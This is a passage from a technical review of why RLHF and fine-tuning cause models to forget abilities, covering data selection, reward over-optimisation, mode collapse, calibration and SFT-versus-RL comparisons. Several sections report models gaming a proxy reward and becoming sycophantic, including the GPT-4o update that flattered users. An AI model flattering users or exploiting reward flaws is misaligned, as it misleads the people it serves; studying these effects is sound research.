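The second part is the difference in length between the two answers. The margin m that DPO widens depends on each answer's total log-probability over all its tokens, not the average per token. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. That increases m by 3 − 1 = 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. A large difference in length can therefore produce large changes to the weights for little benefit.

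The third part measures how much vocabulary a pair shares with data on general abilities such as mathematics and programming. BALIGN treats high similarity as a risk, so it favors pairs that look unlike data on the abilities it is meant to protect. It rescales each of the three parts to run from 0 to 1 and adds them, counting the third part double for the study's second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

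Kim and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, with over 42,000 training pairs of each kind. They trained with DPO and compared the 5% of pairs that BALIGN selects with the full set, a random 5%, and the pairs selected by nine other methods. The first figure in each cell of the table is the forgetting score, which is the average loss in percentage points over five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, programming and mathematics. The second is the gain in preference accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability.

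| Model and preferences | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / +3.76 | 2.09 / +3.16 | 0.86 / +4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / +8.67 | 1.08 / +7.00 | 0.93 / +10.82 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / +3.33 | 1.13 / +1.92 | 0.38 / +3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / +8.06 | 0.70 / +3.46 | 0.13 / +8.37 |

BALIGN led to the least forgetting in all four cases, but its margin over random selection was sometimes very small. For Llama and harmlessness it was 0.15 points, and solving one more problem on the programming test would account for most of that.

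Training on the random 5% reduced forgetting by 51% to 80%, even though that sample has the same mix of topics as the full set and leaves out the same abilities. This is a problem for the view that the loss comes from what the data leaves out. The difference was the amount of training, which on the helpfulness data fell from about 1,000 weight updates to about 50.

The amount of training doesn't fully explain the loss either. Selective DPO, one of the nine competing methods, also trained on 5% of the pairs, but forgetting on Llama was 5.18 points for helpfulness and 5.41 for harmlessness, about as much as with the full set. So the choice of pairs matters a great deal, but it is still unclear whether their topics are the reason.

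Kim and colleagues tested each part of the risk score by sorting the pairs into five equal groups and training Llama on one group at a time. Forgetting rose from 0.08 points in the group with the least risky reference margins to 3.48 in the group with the riskiest. Across the groups sorted by difference in length, it rose from 0.38 to 2.19, though not steadily. Forgetting showed no clear trend with similarity to the general data, at 0.95 points in the least similar group and 0.85 in the most similar. Similarity did matter for learning the preferences, where the gain was 3.80 points in the least similar group and 1.67 in the most similar.

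If missing topics caused the loss, the pairs that most resembled the general data should have protected the model, and they did not. But the measure compares words rather than skills, and a conversation about school fees can share a lot of vocabulary with an arithmetic problem without containing any arithmetic. All five groups also came from the same collection of conversations, so even the most similar one may have included few problems to solve. The result suggests that text with similar vocabulary is not enough to preserve an ability. Experiments that add real mathematics to the feedback would be needed to test whether it preserves mathematical ability.

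### Rare skills that survived and common ones that fell

InstructGPT is a counterexample to the simplest form of the data view. Code and languages other than English made up a tiny part of its fine-tuning data, yet it followed instructions in both better than GPT-3. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. InstructGPT also answered questions about code more reliably. Training on mostly English requests had evidently taught it something general about following requests.

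The example is weaker than it looks. Ouyang and colleagues picked the prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred. A similar request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English. The model in these examples was trained on pretraining text as well as the feedback, so its training may have included more French and code than the list of prompts suggests. The same model also translated French into English worse than GPT-3 did, even though it had become better at following instructions in French. An ability can therefore spread to topics that the feedback hardly covers without preventing the loss of other abilities there.

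This view has difficulty explaining the loss in reading comprehension, because the feedback did cover something similar. In 19.4% of the reward model's training prompts, the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, as in SQuAD, yet SQuAD showed the largest fall in the table. One possible reason is that SQuAD's reference answers are short phrases, while the contractors were judging whether an answer would help a customer. Since the score depends on words shared with the reference answer, a correct full sentence would score lower than the bare phrase. If this is the reason, the feedback included the task but encouraged a different kind of answer, and more prompts of the same sort would not have helped.

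Coverage alone cannot explain a decline that Ouyang and colleagues found in a longer training run. They trained their smallest model on 512,000 answers instead of the usual 256,000, with the pretraining text still in the mix, and repeated the run with three random seeds. Early in training, the models scored higher than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, but by the end they scored slightly lower on both, even though the range of the data had not changed. A defender of the data view could reply that the longer run needed a larger share of old text, but then the amount of optimisation would matter too. The result fits equally well with two other explanations, that the model moved too far from its starting point or that training optimised the reward too much.

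The success of pretraining text doesn't show what caused the loss either, because old data would counteract the loss whatever had produced it. In the two-weight model, retraining on task A restores the output on A whether an unrelated task or a badly chosen reward for a related one moved the weights. The pretraining passages also contained no human ratings, so their success does not show that ratings of translations or reading exercises would have worked as well. To show that the choice of topics caused the loss, the team would have had to train two models in the same way, one with feedback on the missing topics and one without.

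Some developers now deliberately leave mathematics out of the feedback data. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning on about 4.65 million worked answers to mathematics problems. For the next stage, RLHF, the team removed every mathematics and competitive-programming prompt to reduce interference between domains. If the simplest form of the data view is right, this should make forgetting worse, because it removes the examples that would preserve mathematical ability. The choice makes sense if a score based on human preferences is a poor guide to whether a proof or program is correct, and training on that score would do more damage than leaving the subject out.

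## The view that optimising a narrow reward causes the loss

According to the reward view, RLHF makes a model worse because the score it optimises leaves out much of what matters. People value many qualities in an answer, including accuracy, visible working and a willingness to disagree with them, but a reward model gives each answer only one number. Training then changes the model to raise that number. Nothing in this process preserves a quality that the score leaves out, so strong enough training will remove that quality if it lowers the reward even slightly. More feedback prompts would not help, because their answers would be judged by the same incomplete score.

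*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) defends an especially strong version of this view. When a person marks one of two answers as better, the choice records almost none of the person's reasons. It captures only surface features that tend to accompany good answers, such as agreement with the user. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because the fault is in the structure of the signal.

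### The optimum under a KL penalty

A short calculation shows how strong the pressure can be. Take one prompt with a finite set of possible answers. RLHF looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise

J = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where r(y) is the reward for answer y and π₀ is the reference model. The sum after β is the KL divergence. Now multiply each old probability by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

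π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in J, the π₀ terms cancel and leave

J = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Here β ln Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. J is therefore highest when π = π*, where each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β).

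Suppose the reference model gives a good answer with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.6, and the rewards are 1 and 0:

| Answer | Old probability | Reward | New probability, β = 0.5 | New probability, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.99993 |
| Bad | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.00007 |

When β = 0.5, the good answer's weight is 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 and the bad answer's is 0.6, so the good answer's probability is 2.96/3.56 ≈ 0.83. When β = 0.1, the good answer's 0.4 is multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, instead of e².

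Developers want this when the reward is right, but the same arithmetic magnifies trivial preferences. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and people choose the shorter one 52.5% of the time, an accurate reward model would score the shorter one 0.1 higher. With β at 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, the odds in favour of the shorter answer grow by a factor of exp(0.1/0.02), about 148, and its probability rises from 50% to 99.3%. If only the longer answer showed the working for a calculation, the working would almost disappear, even though raters preferred that answer nearly half the time. Training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, so the real shift would be smaller.

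### Over-optimisation

A reward model trained on a limited number of comparisons also makes mistakes, and optimisation pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), at OpenAI, measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion weights from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. Then they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of these pairs and optimised a language model against a proxy while recording the gold score.

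They optimised the proxy score with PPO, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, mostly without a KL penalty. They also used best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Best-of-n sampling can't cause forgetting because it changes no weights, so over-optimisation and forgetting must be distinct.

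The gold score follows a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. Setting the initial model's score to zero, Gao and colleagues found

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

PPO: R = d(a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. They chose the best-of-n curve using data for n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d ≈ 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20, where the gold score is 1.8. The score returns to zero at a divergence of about 148. Between these two points the model is worse than it was at its best but still better than the reference model. A fall from the peak is therefore not yet forgetting, although the average score could hide the loss of a particular quality.

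Random errors in the proxy explain only part of the curve. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and true scores were also normally distributed, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. In other experiments with InstructGPT's prompts, the team had seen optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the fall, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

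Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. It only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that PPO moved much further in KL than best-of-n for the same amount of over-optimisation, so the damage does not depend only on how far a model has moved.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these findings by fitting the PPO curve to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements of the answers in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Over-optimisation evidently does not require reinforcement learning. Correcting for length in the same experiments did not fix the problem and may have made it worse, so a developer can't assume that removing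 one known flaw from the objective will be enough.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far optimisation can usefully go with a given amount of preference data. The square root in Gao's curves has a simple source. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average when n is large, and selecting it costs about ln n of KL. Aouad and colleagues model answers as draws of this kind and prove that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

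σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving the model further brings no more benefit and risks over-optimisation.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gold score, compared with 99.0% for ln M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 40%. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model instead of training one, so the safe distance for RLHF itself may differ.

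These results do not refute the claim in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* that more data cannot help, because they concern a different kind of error. In both gold-model studies, the labels come from the true reward, with random noise at most. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out the difference between what raters choose and what people want. More comparisons can help a reward model match the raters' choices more closely, but they can't correct a bias in those choices.

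### Less variety and less reliable confidence

Optimising a reward can also narrow the range of a model's answers. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and following instructions. The main experiments used LLaMA, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta, and others used OPT models of five sizes. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each input and measured how much the answers varied in wording and meaning and how often they contradicted one another. Answers to the same input varied substantially less after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning alone, and on some measures even answers to different inputs were more alike.

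The RLHF models nevertheless did better on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for summarisers trained on Reddit posts. Their advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data, so the narrower range of answers did not come with a weaker general ability to do the task. Lost variety is therefore hard to treat as a sign that a model has forgotten how to do something.

The formula for the optimum accounts for much of the narrowing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in reward become exponentially large differences in probability. Two equally rewarded answers keep the probability ratio they had in the reference model, so equal rewards don't restore variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method with probability 0.30, by a rare one with probability 0.01,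 and otherwise fails. If both solutions earn the same reward and β is very small, the probabilities become about 0.97 and 0.03. The rare method is now more likely than before, but it is still thirty times less likely than the common one, and lowering β further doesn't change that ratio.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too, so the KL penalty prevents a complete collapse. This is true, but at β = 0.1 the bad answer in the earlier example would appear only about once in 15,000 attempts, and a useful answer with a slightly low score could become just as rare. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a few answers to maximising the average reward, and says the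 KL penalty only opposes that pressure.

GX-Chen and colleagues also tried raising the reward for good answers that the reference model rarely gives. They report more variety with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. Because this changes the reward and not the training algorithm, the result is fairly direct evidence that the objective causes the narrowing. There may be other causes. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of a model's next-token predictions and of its complete answers.

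Calibration can also decline. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described a pretrained model that was well calibrated but became less so after post-training. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same risk for RLHF models in general and notes that their probabilities shift towards the answers that were already more likely.

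Even a perfectly accurate reward can have this effect. Suppose a model cannot tell apart a group of questions where answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7. If each right answer receives a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives A a probability of 99.2%. The model is now right about 70% of the time, up from 58% when it divided its answers between A and B, but its probability for A is 29 points too high. A better reward model would not prevent this loss of calibration, because the reward depends only on whether answers are right, not on whether the model's probabilities are accurate.

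### Agreement as a shortcut to reward

A reward can also favour the wrong answer, as often happens with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are mistaken. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the formula for the optimum to show that optimisation makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is larger for the reference model's agreeing answers than for its corrections. The effect is small if the reference model already agrees almost always or almost never. The bias that optimisation amplifies comes from the raters, who may prefer a supportive answer or share the user's mistake.

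The team tested this on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it, and publicly available reward models scored them. The answers endorsing the mistake scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then applied best-of-n sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of n answers. As n increased, agreement with the user's mistake became more common on these questions and less common on the rest, so the same method made the model more or less honest depending on what the reward favoured.

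OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The rollout to users began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

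OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the company thinks the new signal probably made the shift larger.

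OpenAI's tests before the release did not prevent the sycophancy. Its standard evaluations, which cover mathematics, programming and conversation, "generally looked good". In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought that its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the model. The trial was a poor check on a reward based partly on users' approval, because it also relied on their approval and could miss the same fault.

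This is the clearest public example of a reward change making a widely used model worse, although OpenAI called its account an early assessment and had changed several things at once. The model's behaviour got worse, but this does not prove that it lost a capability. OpenAI reported no decline in mathematics or programming, though it published no scores. The model improved with a new system prompt, which suggests that it could still give more balanced answers when told to. Restoring an earlier version provides no evidence about what the withdrawn one could do.

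### Harm beyond the trained prompts

The formula for the optimum applies to one prompt at a time, which limits what it can explain. If a model had a separate set of parameters for every prompt, the RLHF objective would be a weighted sum of one J for each training prompt. A prompt that never occurred in training would have a weight of zero, so its parameters would stay the same and the model would answer it exactly as before. Training only on email prompts, even with an absurd reward, would leave the model's answers to algebra problems unchanged. A narrow reward can therefore directly damage the answers it trains, but it can affect other abilities only through shared parameters.

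The two-weight model described earlier shows how little this second kind of harm may depend on the quality of the reward. Task A requires an output of 1, and the model begins with the weights (1, 0), which give an output of 1 on both tasks. Suppose that the right output for task B is 0, but that a faulty training signal may demand something else. Training on B alone until it meets the demand gives these results:

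| Output demanded on B | Error on B after training | Output on A (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 0 | 0.5 |
| −1 (faulty) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (faulty) | 1 | 1 |

The two faulty signals are equally wrong about B. One reduces the output on A to zero, while the other leaves it unchanged because the model's answer already matches that signal. The correct signal halves the output on A. The damage to A depends on how the signal changes the weight that both tasks use.

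In practice the separation is less clean, because almost every question a user asks is new to the model. If each prompt had its own parameters, RLHF would be useless outside its training prompts. Its benefits therefore also depend on shared weights, including the better results on unfamiliar inputs that Kirk and colleagues found. Shared weights can also spread the behaviour the reward favours to other subjects. A model rewarded for brevity in emails might start to shorten its proofs, and the content of the reward would then have caused a loss in mathematics even though none of the feedback was about mathematics.

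To distinguish this from ordinary interference between tasks, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same emails, rewarding short answers in one and long answers in the other, and compare them at the same distance from the reference model. If only the copy trained for short answers became worse at mathematics, rewarding brevity would be the likely cause. Equal losses in both copies would suggest that changes to shared weights were responsible.

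InstructGPT's losses in reading comprehension and translation look more like interference than over-optimisation of the reward. Mixing pretraining text into the RLHF training reversed most of them without any change to the reward model. Supervised fine-tuning can also cause forgetting, even though it has no reward to over-optimise. The reward view is much stronger for sycophancy and lost variety, because changing the reward changes both in the direction the formula predicts.

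How RLHF is likely to harm a model's mathematics depends on whether the feedback covers mathematics. If people rate solutions, the reward model may learn to favour confident explanations over correct ones, and RLHF will then train that error directly into the model's mathematical answers. Excluding mathematics from the feedback, as Nemotron-Cascade does, avoids this problem, but training on the remaining feedback could still affect mathematics because it changes weights that the model uses for both.

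## The view that any training forgets in proportion to how far it moves the model

If training on emails can make a model worse at algebra by changing weights that both tasks use, so can any other training that changes those weights. On the distance view, RLHF causes serious forgetting only when it moves the model far from its starting point. The best evidence for this view is that SFT usually causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning when the two are compared.

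### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same prompts

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics questions, chemistry questions and tool use, which requires correct calls to outside programs. For each task they trained dozens of models on the same prompts, some with SFT and some with the kind of RLVR described earlier, which rewards only success and has no KL penalty. The RLVR runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comparing groups of 64 answers to the same question.

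SFT needs full solutions to train on, but the mathematics questions came only with final answers. The team therefore used DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model, to generate up to 16 solutions to each question and kept one that reached the right answer. They used GPT-4o in the same way for the chemistry questions.

The researchers used six benchmarks to measure what the models had lost: HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, TruthfulQA for resisting popular misconceptions, MMLU for general knowledge, IFEval for following instructions and HumanEval for programming. Because a badly chosen learning rate could have made either method look worse than it is, they varied the settings widely and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities that each method achieved.

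With reinforcement learning, accuracy on the new task rose while scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed. With SFT, the model reached similar accuracy only by losing earlier abilities. The contrast was sharpest in mathematics, where even a small gain on the new task came with a steep drop in earlier abilities. In chemistry and tool use, the SFT model kept some of its earlier abilities when accuracy on the new task was modest, but lost them quickly as that accuracy rose. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

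A fall in benchmark scores might reflect only a change in answer format. To check, the team compared the models' internal responses to random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after training, on a scale where 1 means the relations between paragraphs are unchanged. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, while SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56, so SFT had altered more than the format.

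### Measuring the distance

To find out what predicts forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues built ParityMNIST, a task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network first learned from 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 images of clothing. For the digits, it only had to get odd or even right, so any even label was correct for a 4. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothing.

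Many networks can solve this task perfectly, and some are much further from the starting network than others. Suppose that, for a picture of a 4, the starting network gives each of the five even labels a probability of 0.18 and the odd labels 0.10 in total. The nearest network that is always right gives each even label 0.20. Its KL divergence from the starting network, averaged over the new probabilities, is ln(0.20/0.18), or about 0.11. In one of the SFT experiments, the training data labelled every even digit 0. A network that learned this completely would be equally accurate, but its KL divergence would be ln(1/0.18), or about 1.71, which is 16 times as large.

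When the team plotted the loss on clothing against the KL divergence measured on the digits, the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on one curve. A quadratic in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models it explained 71%, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in their estimates. Because the relationship is a curve, "in proportion" describes it only loosely.

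Averaging the KL divergence over the trained model's probabilities instead of the starting model's gave an R² of 0.93 in the small task. Measures of how much the weights had changed did worse, at 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activations reached only 0.55. Large changes to the weights sometimes caused no forgetting, and small ones sometimes did. On this view, what matters is therefore how far apart the two models' outputs are.

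If distance is the cause, SFT should forget very little when its examples lie close to the starting model. In one test, the SFT labels came from the distribution closest to the starting model among those that always give correct answers. SFT on these labels preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. In another test, SFT on data from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old one. The damage from SFT therefore depends on the answers it copies and is not inherent to the method.

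### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Take one prompt, and let p be the starting model's distribution over answers. Let S be the set of right answers and p(S) their total probability. Removing the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives a new distribution, p_S. For any distribution q that contains only right answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p_S) − ln p(S).

The last term is the same for every q, so the distance is smallest when q = p_S. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 moves the model towards p_S at every step, because it samples answers from the model and strengthens the right ones in proportion to how often they occur. SFT moves the model towards whatever answers the data contain.

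Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning converges to the nearest solution that always earns the reward. They acknowledge that neural networks do not generally meet these conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but guarantees nothing about a real model.

GRPO differs from SFT in another way too, because it also makes wrong answers less likely. To separate the two differences, the team compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

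| Source of the answers | Learns from right answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed data from other models | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE samples answers from the model and trains it only on the right ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO, trains on pairs of right and wrong answers. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE, which use on-policy data, reached the same accuracy as the other two with much smaller KL divergences, so the divergence depended on where the answers came from and not on whether training included wrong ones.

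### A second comparison across models and tasks

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 8 billion weights each. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested it on the other two tasks, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on two sets of safety questions. For SFT, they used only the correct answers from a Llama model with 70 billion weights.

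The next table gives the results for the larger model of each family. In each cell, the first figure is the gain on the new task in percentage points and the second is the average drop on the other tasks. A negative drop is a small improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
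| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO lost at most 3.4 points, while SFT lost between 5.6 and 38.5. SFT also made the Llama model worse at conversation. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's replies with GPT-4's, it won 41.6% of comparisons before training, none after SFT on Countdown, and 42.0% after GRPO on the same task. The fall to zero may be largely due to a change in how the model replies, but it shows how badly training on arithmetic alone can affect a chatbot.

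The researchers then looked for the feature of GRPO that protects the model. Removing its KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm, lacks GRPO's advantage estimator, which compares each answer's reward with the rest of its group. It usually learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Learning less cannot fully explain why it forgot little, because when Qwen was trained on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT and forgot nothing, while SFT lost 29.2 points.

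That leaves on-policy data as the most likely cause. Chen and colleagues also varied how recently the model had generated its training data. In Self-SFT, a version of SFT, the starting model generated five answers to each prompt and then trained on the correct ones, but it still forgot a great deal. When the model generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, it forgot little or nothing, and it was about as accurate as after SFT on the larger model's answers, or more accurate.

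On the simplest account of distance, Self-SFT's training data should have been nearly ideal, because they are samples from p_S, the nearest distribution that is always right. Yet when the smallest Llama model was trained this way on MMLU, it ended at a KL divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks, while GRPO ended at 4.1 and lost 0.3. A likely reason is that a few fixed answers represent the distribution poorly, and repeated training on them teaches the model to reproduce them. Fresh samples would keep correcting this. The distribution the data initially come from therefore matters less than whether the data are updated as the model changes.

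### Lai and colleagues' rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, had found the same difference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that takes images as well as text. They trained it on seven tasks in succession. With SFT, accuracy on the first task, a set of science questions, fell from 95.2% to 76.1% by the end of the series. On MMMU, a test of general knowledge with images, SFT lowered the score from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%.

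They agreed that the KL penalty was not the main reason but did not credit on-policy data. According to Chen and colleagues, they originally argued that the advantage estimator restrains the updates. Shenfeld and colleagues describe the explanation as learning from wrong answers. The results for REINFORCE count against the advantage estimator explanation, and those for 1–0 REINFORCE and SimPO count against the explanation based on wrong answers.

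A revised version of the study from June 2026 gives a different explanation, that reinforcement learning concentrates on questions the model can sometimes solve. GRPO weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the question has no effect on the model. SFT has no such filter, so it also trains the model to copy answers to questions it could not have solved.

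This explanation is close to the on-policy one. With 1–0 REINFORCE, the model also learns nothing from a question until it happens to answer it correctly, so in both accounts the model learns only from answers it can already produce.

The comparison by Lai and colleagues is also less even than the other two. Their learning rate for SFT was ten times the rate for reinforcement learning, and their SFT batches were much smaller, so SFT had more chances to move the model. This objection is weaker against *RL's Razor* because Shenfeld's team tried a wide range of settings. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for SFT, it forgot less but could not match its earlier accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

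### Old and new outputs in one model

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* also uses the mixture model described earlier, where s is the old kind of output's share of the probability, to compare the two methods. Suppose again that the two kinds don't overlap, and that the model already produces each of them perfectly. SFT on new examples alone, which drives s to zero, then minimises

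KL(new data‖model) = ln(1/(1 − s)).

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises the divergence in the other direction, from the model to a target. The optimum derived in the previous section is such a target, with each old probability multiplied by exp(r/β), so it keeps some trace of the starting model. If the old kind has a share α in the target, the quantity to minimise is

KL(model‖target) = s ln(s/α) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − α)).

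Its derivative, ln(s/α) − ln((1 − s)/(1 − α)), is zero when s = α. Here are both losses for a target that is half old:

| Old share s | SFT on new data only | Reverse KL, target half old |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

Both losses fall as the model's old share drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Below 0.5, SFT keeps reducing the old share, while the reverse KL would penalise any further reduction.

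When the two kinds of output overlap, training on the new kind can also distort the old one. The paper treats them as two normal distributions with the same spread, whose centres are δ standard deviations apart. If the model already represents the old distribution correctly, training with the reverse KL can shift that representation only through outputs that could belong to either kind. The bound on this shift depends on the overlap, exp(−δ²/8), which is about 0.61 when δ = 2 and 0.01 when δ = 6. Training on the new kind therefore hardly affects the old one when the two are far apart.

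However, the calculation gives the two methods different information. The reverse KL preserves the old kind of output because its target contains that kind, while the SFT data do not. If half the SFT data were old, SFT would also end at an old share of one half. The target for reinforcement learning contains only as much of the old behaviour as the reward allows. If the model starts with an old share of 0.9, but new outputs earn a reward of 1, old ones earn 0 and β is 0.1, the optimum gives the old kind about 0.04% of the probability. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove an old way of answering the same prompts if it earns less reward, as written working might.

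Chen and colleagues also simulated their mixture model with finite samples. When the starting model had a single peak, forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, lost slightly less of the old distribution than reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning (0.64 against 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1). When the starting model had separate peaks for the old and new tasks, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning left the old peak largely intact. They think the second case is more like a real language model. But reinforcement learning also began to forget as they moved the new target further from both peaks.

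### How correct examples can cause errors

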